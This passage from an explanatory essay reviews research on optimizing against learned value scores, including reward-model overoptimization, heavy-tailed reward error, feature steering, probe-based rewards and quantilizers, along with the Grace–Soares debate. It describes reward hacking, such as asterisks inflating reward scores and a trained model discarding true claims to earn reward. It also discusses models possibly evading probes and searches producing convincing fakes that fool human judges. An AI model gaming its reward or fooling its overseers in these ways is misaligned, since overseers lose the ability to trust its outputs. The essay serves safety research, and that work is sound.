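where e(t) is the model's activity at the prompt's last token. Dividing by the length of e(t) means that only its direction counts, so no prompt can score higher than ‖v‖. A latent's activity has no such built-in ceiling.

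The search changed the models' behavior. The main result is a sycophancy score of 49.90%, compared with 79.24%, where lower is better. But a model that picked randomly between two possible answers would agree with the user about half the time, so a score near 50% doesn't by itself show that the model answered more honestly.

The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. Starting the search from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts without much loss of effect. Saini and colleagues want to control behaviour, so they care more about whether a prompt works than whether it reads naturally.

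This is some evidence that optimizing against a value-related direction leads to odd text, but it doesn't directly test the worry about value representations. The search pushed activity away from a bad trait, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, the opposite of "sycophancy" need not be honesty. The prompts were also meant to change the model's answers, so they could succeed without resembling honest text.

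No published study seems to have run an unconstrained search for the text that most excites a feature for honesty or kindness, then checked whether that text still has anything to do with the concept. The closest evidence concerns the answers that score highest under reward models, which are trained to score whole replies. If an honesty feature behaved like the "example" neuron, the text that most excites it would probably be a string of words such as "honestly", "truthful" and "candid", which would be on topic but would not describe anyone being honest.

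## What happens when language models are pushed towards value-related scores

The work on images suggests that unconstrained optimization of a language model against a score for helpfulness, honesty or another value would end in nonsense with a very high score. A prior, such as a penalty for unnatural text, should help until the optimization becomes too strong. The results should also exaggerate features that raise the score but aren't part of the value, just as the pictures optimized for dumbbells included arms.

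Several kinds of experiment come close to testing this, but they optimize different things.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the answer that gets the highest reward | The text | The network that computes the reward |
| Selecting or training for high-reward answers | Which answers a language model gives, and in training also its weights | The network that computes the reward |
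| Amplifying a feature | The model's internal activity | The prompt and the weights |
| Training with a feature as the reward | The weights of the model in training | The copy of the model that supplies the feature |

Searching for the highest-scoring answer is activation maximization with text as the input. Training for high reward is more like training an image generator against a scorer. Amplifying a feature involves no search and can put the model into a state that no text would produce.

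### The highest-scoring answers

A reward model is a language model retrained to output a single number, which estimates how much people would like a given answer to a given prompt. Its training data consist of pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. Training usually fits the scores r to the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A lead of 2 therefore means about 88% of people should prefer A. Only differences in score matter, so scores from different reward models can't be compared directly.

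*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten openly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. Scoring them all identified each model's highest-scoring one-token answer to this question, whereas a search over images finds only a local peak.

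The top answers made sense. One small model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave high scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own). Another model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, put "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring answers differed more between the two models. They were slurs and words about violence for the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama model. Both models also scored some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the models score the mention of a group as if it were an offensive statement about that group.

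The ten models' scores also differed from one another, although all ten models did well on the same public benchmark. Christian and colleagues had them score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where users repeatedly choose between two items. On average, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the website's users matched on about 65% (guessing would give 50%). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users' top item was "Universe", which the models placed around 320th on average. The users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures of the items, but neither fact can explain why the models' scores differ from one another.

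Christian and colleagues then used GCG, the gradient-guided text search, to look for longer answers that the small Gemma model scores highly. "LOVE" had scored 4.56 alone, but it scored 9.05 with two asterisks on each side, which is how chatbots mark bold text. If the scores follow the formula above, about 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one of the highest-scoring answers began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

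Many of these results are ungrammatical, as the image work would lead us to expect, but most have some meaning. They resemble the garbled but on-topic text that most strongly activated the "example" neuron. They also seem to exaggerate features that often accompany good answers, such as clear formatting, warmth and signs of expertise. But the results come from a handful of searches on one small model, and nobody tested whether people would dislike them as much as we would guess.

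### True quality rises, then falls

These searches show which answers get a high reward but don't measure how true quality changes during optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

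The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the original model acts as the prior. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

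The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak when choosing from about 150 answers, and the entire gain would be lost at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

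Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty made the optimization no safer than stopping training earlier would have, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

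Regressional Goodhart error from independent, normally distributed noise would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Because the score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of a different kind or another Goodhart effect is involved. Their experiment can't show whether human ratings would also have fallen, because the gold model is a learned scorer with flaws too.

Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences in a single step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these algorithms, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It also found that models with less capacity, or a smaller KL budget,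 relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that the models also exploited other features.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often take the proxy as given and don't examine how much divergence its training data can support. This matters when using the curves to decide when to stop optimizing, because the location of the peak depends on the proxy and can't be observed directly without a gold model.

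### When a KL penalty can fail completely

The declines above happened far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail even when the optimized model stays very close to the original. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The result depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

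Suppose a language model changes its behaviour only slightly, by giving answers with an error above t with probability 10/t. These answers add at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) × log( (10/t) / P(X > t) )

where P(X > t) is how often the original model gives such an answer.

| Original chance of an error above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
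|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed) | 10 | 10 |

With heavy tails, the model can get the same extra reward by giving increasingly extreme answers increasingly rarely, while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero. The rest of the time it behaves like the original, so its true quality need not improve. In the reweighted prior, the constant Z is infinite for every β, so no penalty strength can keep the extreme answers out.

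When errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the outcome is much better. If true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises it without limit. Independence is essential, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only answers of ordinary quality have any error. Selecting for the highest total reward then favors ordinary answers with large errors, and average quality returns to where it started.

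Kwa and colleagues found that two openly available reward models were probably light-tailed. They also searched for extreme answers on one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, with an accelerated version of GCG. The best result scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from a Llama chatbot averaged 0.33. Giving that result 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same KL divergence.

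So for this reward model, the search did not find scores as enormous as those an image classifier can give static. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might. Their result also makes the decline that Gao and colleagues measured hard to explain simply, because light tails and independent errors should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent. Answers that exploit the proxy may tend to have features that make them worse. OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may also have heavier tails than the ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

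### Amplifying a feature directly

Researchers can also raise a feature's activity directly, without searching for text that activates it. This method, feature steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, using steering strengths from −20 to 20.

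Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Beyond that range the score fell sharply, and at extreme strengths the model sometimes became unusable. The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from pushing activity far outside its normal range and depends little on what a feature means. Anthropic also suggests that adding a constant may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

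Within the safe range, many changes had the intended effect. Raising a feature for an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced measured bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

Other effects were harder to predict. Amplifying a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic had identified the features from the text that activates them, and it concludes that this text is not a reliable guide to what amplifying them does. Amplifying a feature that is active when people discuss honesty might similarly make a model talk about honesty without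 making it more honest.

Steering can also make a model worse in other ways at strengths where it works. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model did not refuse any of the test questions, so refusals do not seem to explain the lower scores.

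Researchers usually deal with this by tuning the strength. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), for example, built steering directions for eight kinds of social bias from 300 examples each, then chose the strength that worked best for each on separate validation data. This is sensible for building a useful tool, but it gives little evidence about what happens as the strength keeps increasing.

Steering only partly tests what optimizing a value representation would do. It shows how the rest of the network reacts when a feature is far more active than usual, but not which text would make the feature that active, or whether any text would.

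### A feature as a training reward

The closest experiment to the proposal of optimizing for an internal representation comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, using its own internal activity to compute the reward. They did this with probes, small networks that read a model's activity and predict some property of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, had labelled the examples used to train the probes. Training then worked as follows:

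1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe picks out the individual claims, and a second flags those that are probably false.
3. The model looks again at each flagged claim and decides whether to keep, correct or withdraw it.
4. A reward probe estimates how likely it is that the correction or withdrawal dealt with the error, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

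The main safeguard is that the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internal activity. This also makes the experiment more like activation maximization, because training searches for text that gets a high score from a fixed network.

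Other safeguards limit the reward for strange text. An unreadable response gets a reward of −0.2, and a vague one gets zero. The probe's score is capped at 0.95, which prevents the extreme rewards that heavy tails produce. A small KL penalty also keeps the model near a reference copy. But Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps in a 360-step run, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved from the original overall.

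False claims fell by 58% with the full system, which included choosing among 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's false claims fell by about 31%, so training accounts for only part of the total.

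There was little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. Without inserted corrections, it made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes to choose among responses from the model before this training. When they chose from 256 responses, the model properly corrected or withdrew about 34% of caught errors, compared with about 17% when they took the first response. Quality kept rising over this range, but 256 is far below the 60,000 responses that Gao and colleagues reached.

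One important weakness of the results is that Gemini judged the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so a consistent error by Gemini could have affected both the labels and the judgments. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They say that further optimization might eventually teach the model to evade the probes.

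Training did exploit one gap in the reward. The probe that flags claims is wrong about once per answer. Before training, the model kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probe had flagged. After training, it kept almost none of them, because keeping a claim always earned zero reward, even if the claim was true. The reported 58% already counts each of these changes as a new error. In about 3% of answers, inserted corrections disrupted the text. In one, the model withdrew its statements about a real US Supreme Court case, said it had never heard of it, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

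## Does the argument carry over from images to values?

The claim that optimizing for a language model's representation of human values would go badly has had no direct test, so it rests on an argument from other cases, mainly images. The argument has four premises:

1. A model represents human values well on ordinary cases.
2. A system aimed at that representation would seek whatever maximizes it.
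3. The maximum of a learned score over a rich space is usually not an instance of the concept.
4. The remedies that worked for images are missing or too costly for values.

If all four are true, a sufficiently capable system optimizing for the representation would probably bring about something that scores extremely well on it but that people would not value. This applies even if the model understands values in everyday situations, because the failure would come from the optimization. Improving that understanding would therefore not be enough to prevent the failure.

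### A dispute about faces

People easily talk past each other about these premises. For example, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) questioned Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description left out boredom, the best future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever.

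Grace replied that this shows what happens when a component is missing altogether, which is little evidence about smaller errors. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But networks trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose, although a child drawing from memory might. She showed eight computer-generated faces from a website, without picking the best ones, and all of them looked normal. She thought an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might well carry them out better than she does.

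Nate Soares of MIRI was not persuaded. He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result does not look much like a human face.

Critics thought that Soares had misunderstood how face generators work. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a sample from the range of faces it has learned. It never maximizes a score for being a face. One critic suggested that "faciest" most naturally means the face produced by the most likely code, which for many generators is a list of zeros. He ran a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA on that code and got an ordinary face.

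Soares's defenders answered that sampling is the wrong comparison. People want a measure of value so that they can choose good outcomes, and choosing means optimizing the score. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a way of judging essays that stays reliable when a writer is trying hard to score well. The most likely essay under a language model is no use to them, because it tends to be one word, or the same word repeated.

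Both sides had evidence, but it was about different networks. Grace's faces show that a network can learn a complicated human concept without dropping parts of it, which supports the first premise. Soares was talking about the network that scores inputs, and the fooling images support him, at least for ordinary classifiers. The all-zeros face doesn't count against him, because the most likely input and the highest-scoring input differ. Some of Grace's readers made a similar point in her defence, saying she had claimed only that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, not that the networks that recognize faces can withstand an adversary.

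### When a close approximation has a bad maximum

Grace also asked how close an AI's values would have to be to ours. People differ from one another, and one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go, so the target is a region rather than a point. An AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than a stranger in charge. She thinks an AI's values could fall outside it because training uses a finite number of examples, or because training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to share the intended values. If developers avoid the second problem, she thinks the remaining gap could be very small.

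Closeness does protect against optimization, provided that it holds everywhere. Suppose the true value of any outcome x is u(x), a model's estimate is v(x), and the two never differ by more than ε. Let x_v be the outcome with the highest estimate and x_u the one with the highest true value. Then

u(x_v) ≥ v(x_v) − ε ≥ v(x_u) − ε ≥ u(x_u) − 2ε

If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100 and an estimate of the score is never off by more than 2 points, the outcome with the highest estimate scores within 4 points of the best. The third premise therefore holds only if the estimate is badly wrong for some outcomes.

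Tests on ordinary cases can't rule that out. The estimate could be exactly right about all but one of a million possible outcomes and still rank that one highest when it is actually the worst. A test on 10,000 random outcomes would have a 1% chance of including it, but a search for the highest estimate would be certain to find it. This example proves that such errors are possible, but not that training tends to produce them. The argument for that depends on the image results.

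An estimate can also go wrong without any isolated error. Grace wrote that she didn't know how to describe a utility function very close to a human one that would still be a disaster. As a candidate, suppose a society divides ten units of effort between safety (a) and freedom (b), and people value the result at a × b. The best division is five units of each, worth 25. Now suppose a model has learned the score 0.6a + 0.4b instead. This score includes both things people care about, and it rises whenever both increase, as people's own valuation does. But it is highest when all ten units go to safety, which people value at zero.

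Whether a small error is catastrophic depends on its form. If the model had learned a^0.55 × b^0.45, which has the right shape but slightly wrong weights, its maximum would be 5.5 units of safety and 4.5 of freedom, worth 24.75. Grace had this kind of difference in mind when she imagined an AI that cares a little too much about satisfaction and not quite enough about joy. Good behaviour on ordinary cases might not distinguish the harmless error from the catastrophic one, because the two scores differ most on extreme outcomes, which are rare in any data.

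Soares and Yudkowsky restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the human sense of taste. Evolution gave our ancestors a liking for sweet food, which was a source of energy in their environment. Once people could make whatever they liked, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to give an AI similar preferences, which match the intended ones during training but differ from them once the AI has more options.

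In this version, the problem arises in the AI's own preferences, even if engineers never aim a search at a feature. The diet soda example is real, but milder than the conclusion drawn from it. People who drink diet soda still eat, and most care about their health. A preference with an odd maximum does less damage when other preferences limit it.

### Valuing something without maximizing an evaluation of it

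The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the second premise. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school, and compares two ways the child might turn out. One child cares about his mother's evaluation of him. A high evaluation she gives by mistake is as good to him as one he earned, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The other child cares about working hard. His idea of hard work may be imprecise, and someone could probably trick him about it, but he has no reason to look for ways to be tricked.

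Activation maximization resembles the first child. Its objective is a high number, so a noise pattern that produces one is a complete success. Turner argues that an agent can have values without having this objective. A kind person doesn't scan every possible action for the one that most excites their sense of kindness. Particular situations, such as a friend in trouble, bring kindness to mind, and it then influences what they do. If they expected such a scan to turn up actions that only seemed kind, their kindness would be a reason not to run it. On this view, the concept of kindness doesn't have to withstand an all-out search, because the agent never runs one.

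This is a good objection to the premise as a claim about every possible agent, but a weaker one if the premise is only about agents that make plans. The child who cares about working hard still has to choose between plans, and he can only choose by how good they seem to him. Suppose each plan's true value and the error in his estimate of it are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If he picks the plan that seems best out of 1,000, its estimated value will average about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3. This gap is due to regressional Goodhart, which occurs even when nobody tries to exploit the errors.

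In that example, the chosen plan is still much better than average. If the errors were usually small but occasionally enormous, a long enough search would end on an enormous error, as it does with image classifiers. So the dispute is about how widely an agent searches and how well it recognizes estimates that it shouldn't trust. Turner can answer that a sensible agent would limit its search for this reason. That is plausible, but the agent would have to know roughly where its own judgement fails, and successful frauds show that people often don't.

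Grace's essay supports Turner with a different argument. True maximization is computationally infeasible, so every real agent falls short of it, and agents can fall far short. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without ever inventing a strange new way to do it. She also doubts that customers would want the most relentless maximizer. Employers tend to prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers cause damage, buyers also have a reason to choose something milder.

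The usual reply is that competition favours systems that find better plans, even if most systems are mild. Grace partly anticipates this. She expects the market to produce more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount.

Developers could make the second premise true by design, even if it isn't true of agents in general. Wentworth's proposal points the AI's search process at the AI's concept of the target. Unless the search has some built-in limit, that is very close to the system the premise describes. Training against a value score raises the same issue, because training is itself a search, whether or not the finished model does any searching. Turner's objection is therefore best understood as advice about what to build, and it leaves open how to train a system that values honesty the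 way his second child values hard work.

### A rule that stops short of the maximum

One answer is to keep the score but use it less aggressively. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some process that people already consider fairly safe, such as a person doing the same job. It also needs a fraction q, and it works as follows:

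1. Rank the possible actions by their score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, this imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches maximization among the actions that the base distribution allows.

The guarantee follows from the third step. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution can make any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

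expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ

This holds even if nobody has thought of the harm, and however wrong the score is. Suppose one in a million of a person's possible actions would be a disaster that gets the highest score. A maximizer would choose that action every time, while a quantilizer with q = 1% would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average.

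This is a stronger protection than a KL penalty because it limits how much more likely each answer can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average over answers. With heavy-tailed errors, a model under a KL penalty can give answers that originally had a one-in-a-billion chance 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 0.16. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% would give such an answer at most once in a million tries. Its KL divergence would be much larger, at about 6.9, but the change would be spread over many answers and couldn't be concentrated on the worst one.

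The same limit applies to good actions. If the plan we hope for has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks it at most once in ten million tries. Raising that to one in ten would take a q of one in a hundred million or less. At that setting, the bound on the one-in-a-million disaster is at least 100, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Risk also accumulates across decisions, so a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each time becomes about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions.

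Quantilization therefore weakens the second premise for tasks that people could occasionally do very well. It helps much less with tasks that people could almost never do.

### Substitutes for the image remedies

Each remedy for images relied on something people know about pictures, so a similar remedy for values would need comparable knowledge about plans or outcomes.

| Remedy for images | What makes it work | Possible counterpart for values | Main difficulty |
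|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | A frog is still a frog when the picture moves | Score many rewordings of the same plan and take the average | It doesn't catch a bad plan that scores well in any wording |
| Natural-image prior | Photographs show what images are usually like | A model of the plans people actually make | It penalizes unfamiliar plans, good or bad |
| Robust training | Small pixel changes don't alter what a picture shows | Search for plans that fool the score, and have people relabel them | The same plans may fool the people |

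Rewording the text would remove some of the simplest exploits. The reward model that gave "LOVE" nearly five extra points for a few asterisks could not be exploited that way if developers stripped the formatting and averaged over synonyms. They could also translate a plan into other languages or describe it from the point of view of each person it affects. But while a picture of a frog still shows a frog after a shift of a few pixels, changing a few words can change a plan completely. "The patients agreed to the trial" and "the patients never agreed to the trial" differ by one word. Developers would have to exclude every rewording that makes a moral difference, which takes some of the judgement that the score was supposed to provide.

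### What a prior on plans would buy

The most promising approach for values is to copy the priors that made image generation work, and Grace's defenders argued for doing this. They suggested that a planner could work like classifier guidance, with a score for good futures steering a model of realistic ones. They added that developers could improve both together, so that the score keeps pace with the planner.

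Soares's side agreed that guidance puts real pressure on the score and that the prior keeps the results recognizable. They objected that a prior provides safety by favouring what is typical. This matters little for faces, which are common in photographs, but many of the futures people hope for would look very strange today. And since nobody can predict outcomes perfectly, the prior would in practice apply to plans, which would rule out doing anything too different from what people have done before.

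Suppose the prior gives an ordinary plan a probability of 10⁻² and an unfamiliar one 10⁻¹². Under the reweighted prior, the unfamiliar plan becomes the more likely choice only if its score is higher by more than β × ln(10¹⁰), or about 23β. This margin is the same whether the unfamiliar plan is a cure nobody has thought of or a disaster that happens to score well. Lowering β reduces the margin for both, so only a difference in their scores can favor the cure over the disaster.

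Grace's defenders replied that a planner can be retrained on its own plans, so that unfamiliar plans gradually become typical. People seem to manage this when they imagine futures unlike the present. The hope is reasonable, but retraining moves the prior away from anything people have checked. If the new plans include an exploit, retraining will make it look typical too.

One of Soares's defenders also made a prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those that contain faces. He expected that if a classifier were used to guide the model towards faces, getting good faces without anything nightmarish would be very fiddly or impossible.

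A rough version of this experiment already exists. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) built a diffusion model that draws pictures from captions. Because they worried about faked photographs of real people, they released only a smaller model, trained on data with images of people removed. Prompts alone did not make this model produce recognizable humans. When they guided it with the public version of CLIP, which was trained on many images of people, it produced some recognizable facial expressions, about as good as those from a model trained on ImageNet.

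The result lies between the two positions. The score pulled the generator towards something its training data was meant to exclude, so guidance can reach beyond the prior to some extent. But the output was far from the full model's photorealistic pictures, as the prediction implies.

It is also a loose test, because Nichol and colleagues were checking whether people could misuse the model, not trying to get the best faces possible. The public CLIP had not been trained on the half-noisy images that a diffusion model produces along the way, and they suspected that this lowers the quality of the pictures. They had trained a version of CLIP on noisy images, which generally worked better, but the one they released had been trained on filtered data as well. A guide trained on both faces and noisy images might have done better, but nobody seems to have run that experiment and measured the results.

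For some purposes, staying typical is desirable. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems trained to be as human-like as possible pose little existential risk, unlike long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible. If that is right, a strong prior towards human behaviour makes a system safer, but the same prior also limits it.

### Who checks the answer?

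Every remedy for images also relied on people who could see at a glance whether it had worked. The classifier's error on a fooling image is obvious because anyone can tell that the image isn't a starfish. Ege Erdil pointed out that Grace's analogy fails here, because people are close to perfect at recognizing faces but much less good at recognizing valuable outcomes, or plans that would lead to them. An AI trained on human judgements of value would learn what people recognize as valuable, including their mistakes.

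People make mistakes about faces too, but they can usually correct them by looking again, and they agree about faces far more than they agree about what makes a good world.

This weakens the first premise as well as the fourth. A feature that matches human judgements on ordinary cases might track either what is good or what people would approve of. Developers would find it hard to tell which, because the two differ on the examples that people mislabel.

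One of Soares's defenders argued that even the approval of a large group of tireless, honest human judges would not be a safe target for a powerful optimizer, because an outcome can look good and be bad. If you ask an AI for something very difficult, and faking the result is easier than achieving it, the search will tend to find the fake first. Judging a plan in advance is even harder, because the judges also have to predict its results.

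An AI could build Potemkin villages without intending to deceive anyone, although one critic asked why it would build them unless it were already trying to. The search that produced static labelled "starfish" had no intent to deceive. It kept whatever raised the score, and if an impressive façade raises the score more easily than a real village, a search will keep the façade.

The difficulty is greatest for robust training, the only remedy that fixed the classifier itself, because it needs a correct label for every altered case. When the cases are outcomes rather than images, people would have to supply those labels, and the search would concentrate on the cases where their judgement is least reliable.

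Developers of language models have an advantage over the people who made fooling images, because an AI's concept of human values could keep changing as it learns, and people could correct it whenever it proposed something they disliked. A fixed classifier's errors stay in place until a search finds them. Retraining against fresh attacks protected Hein and colleagues' network far better than a fixed set of examples did. Correcting an AI's concept of values in a similar way works as long as its errors show up as bad proposals that people recognize in time. Timing matters more here than with images, since a researcher can delete an image of static and change the settings, but a plan that someone has already carried out may be impossible to undo.
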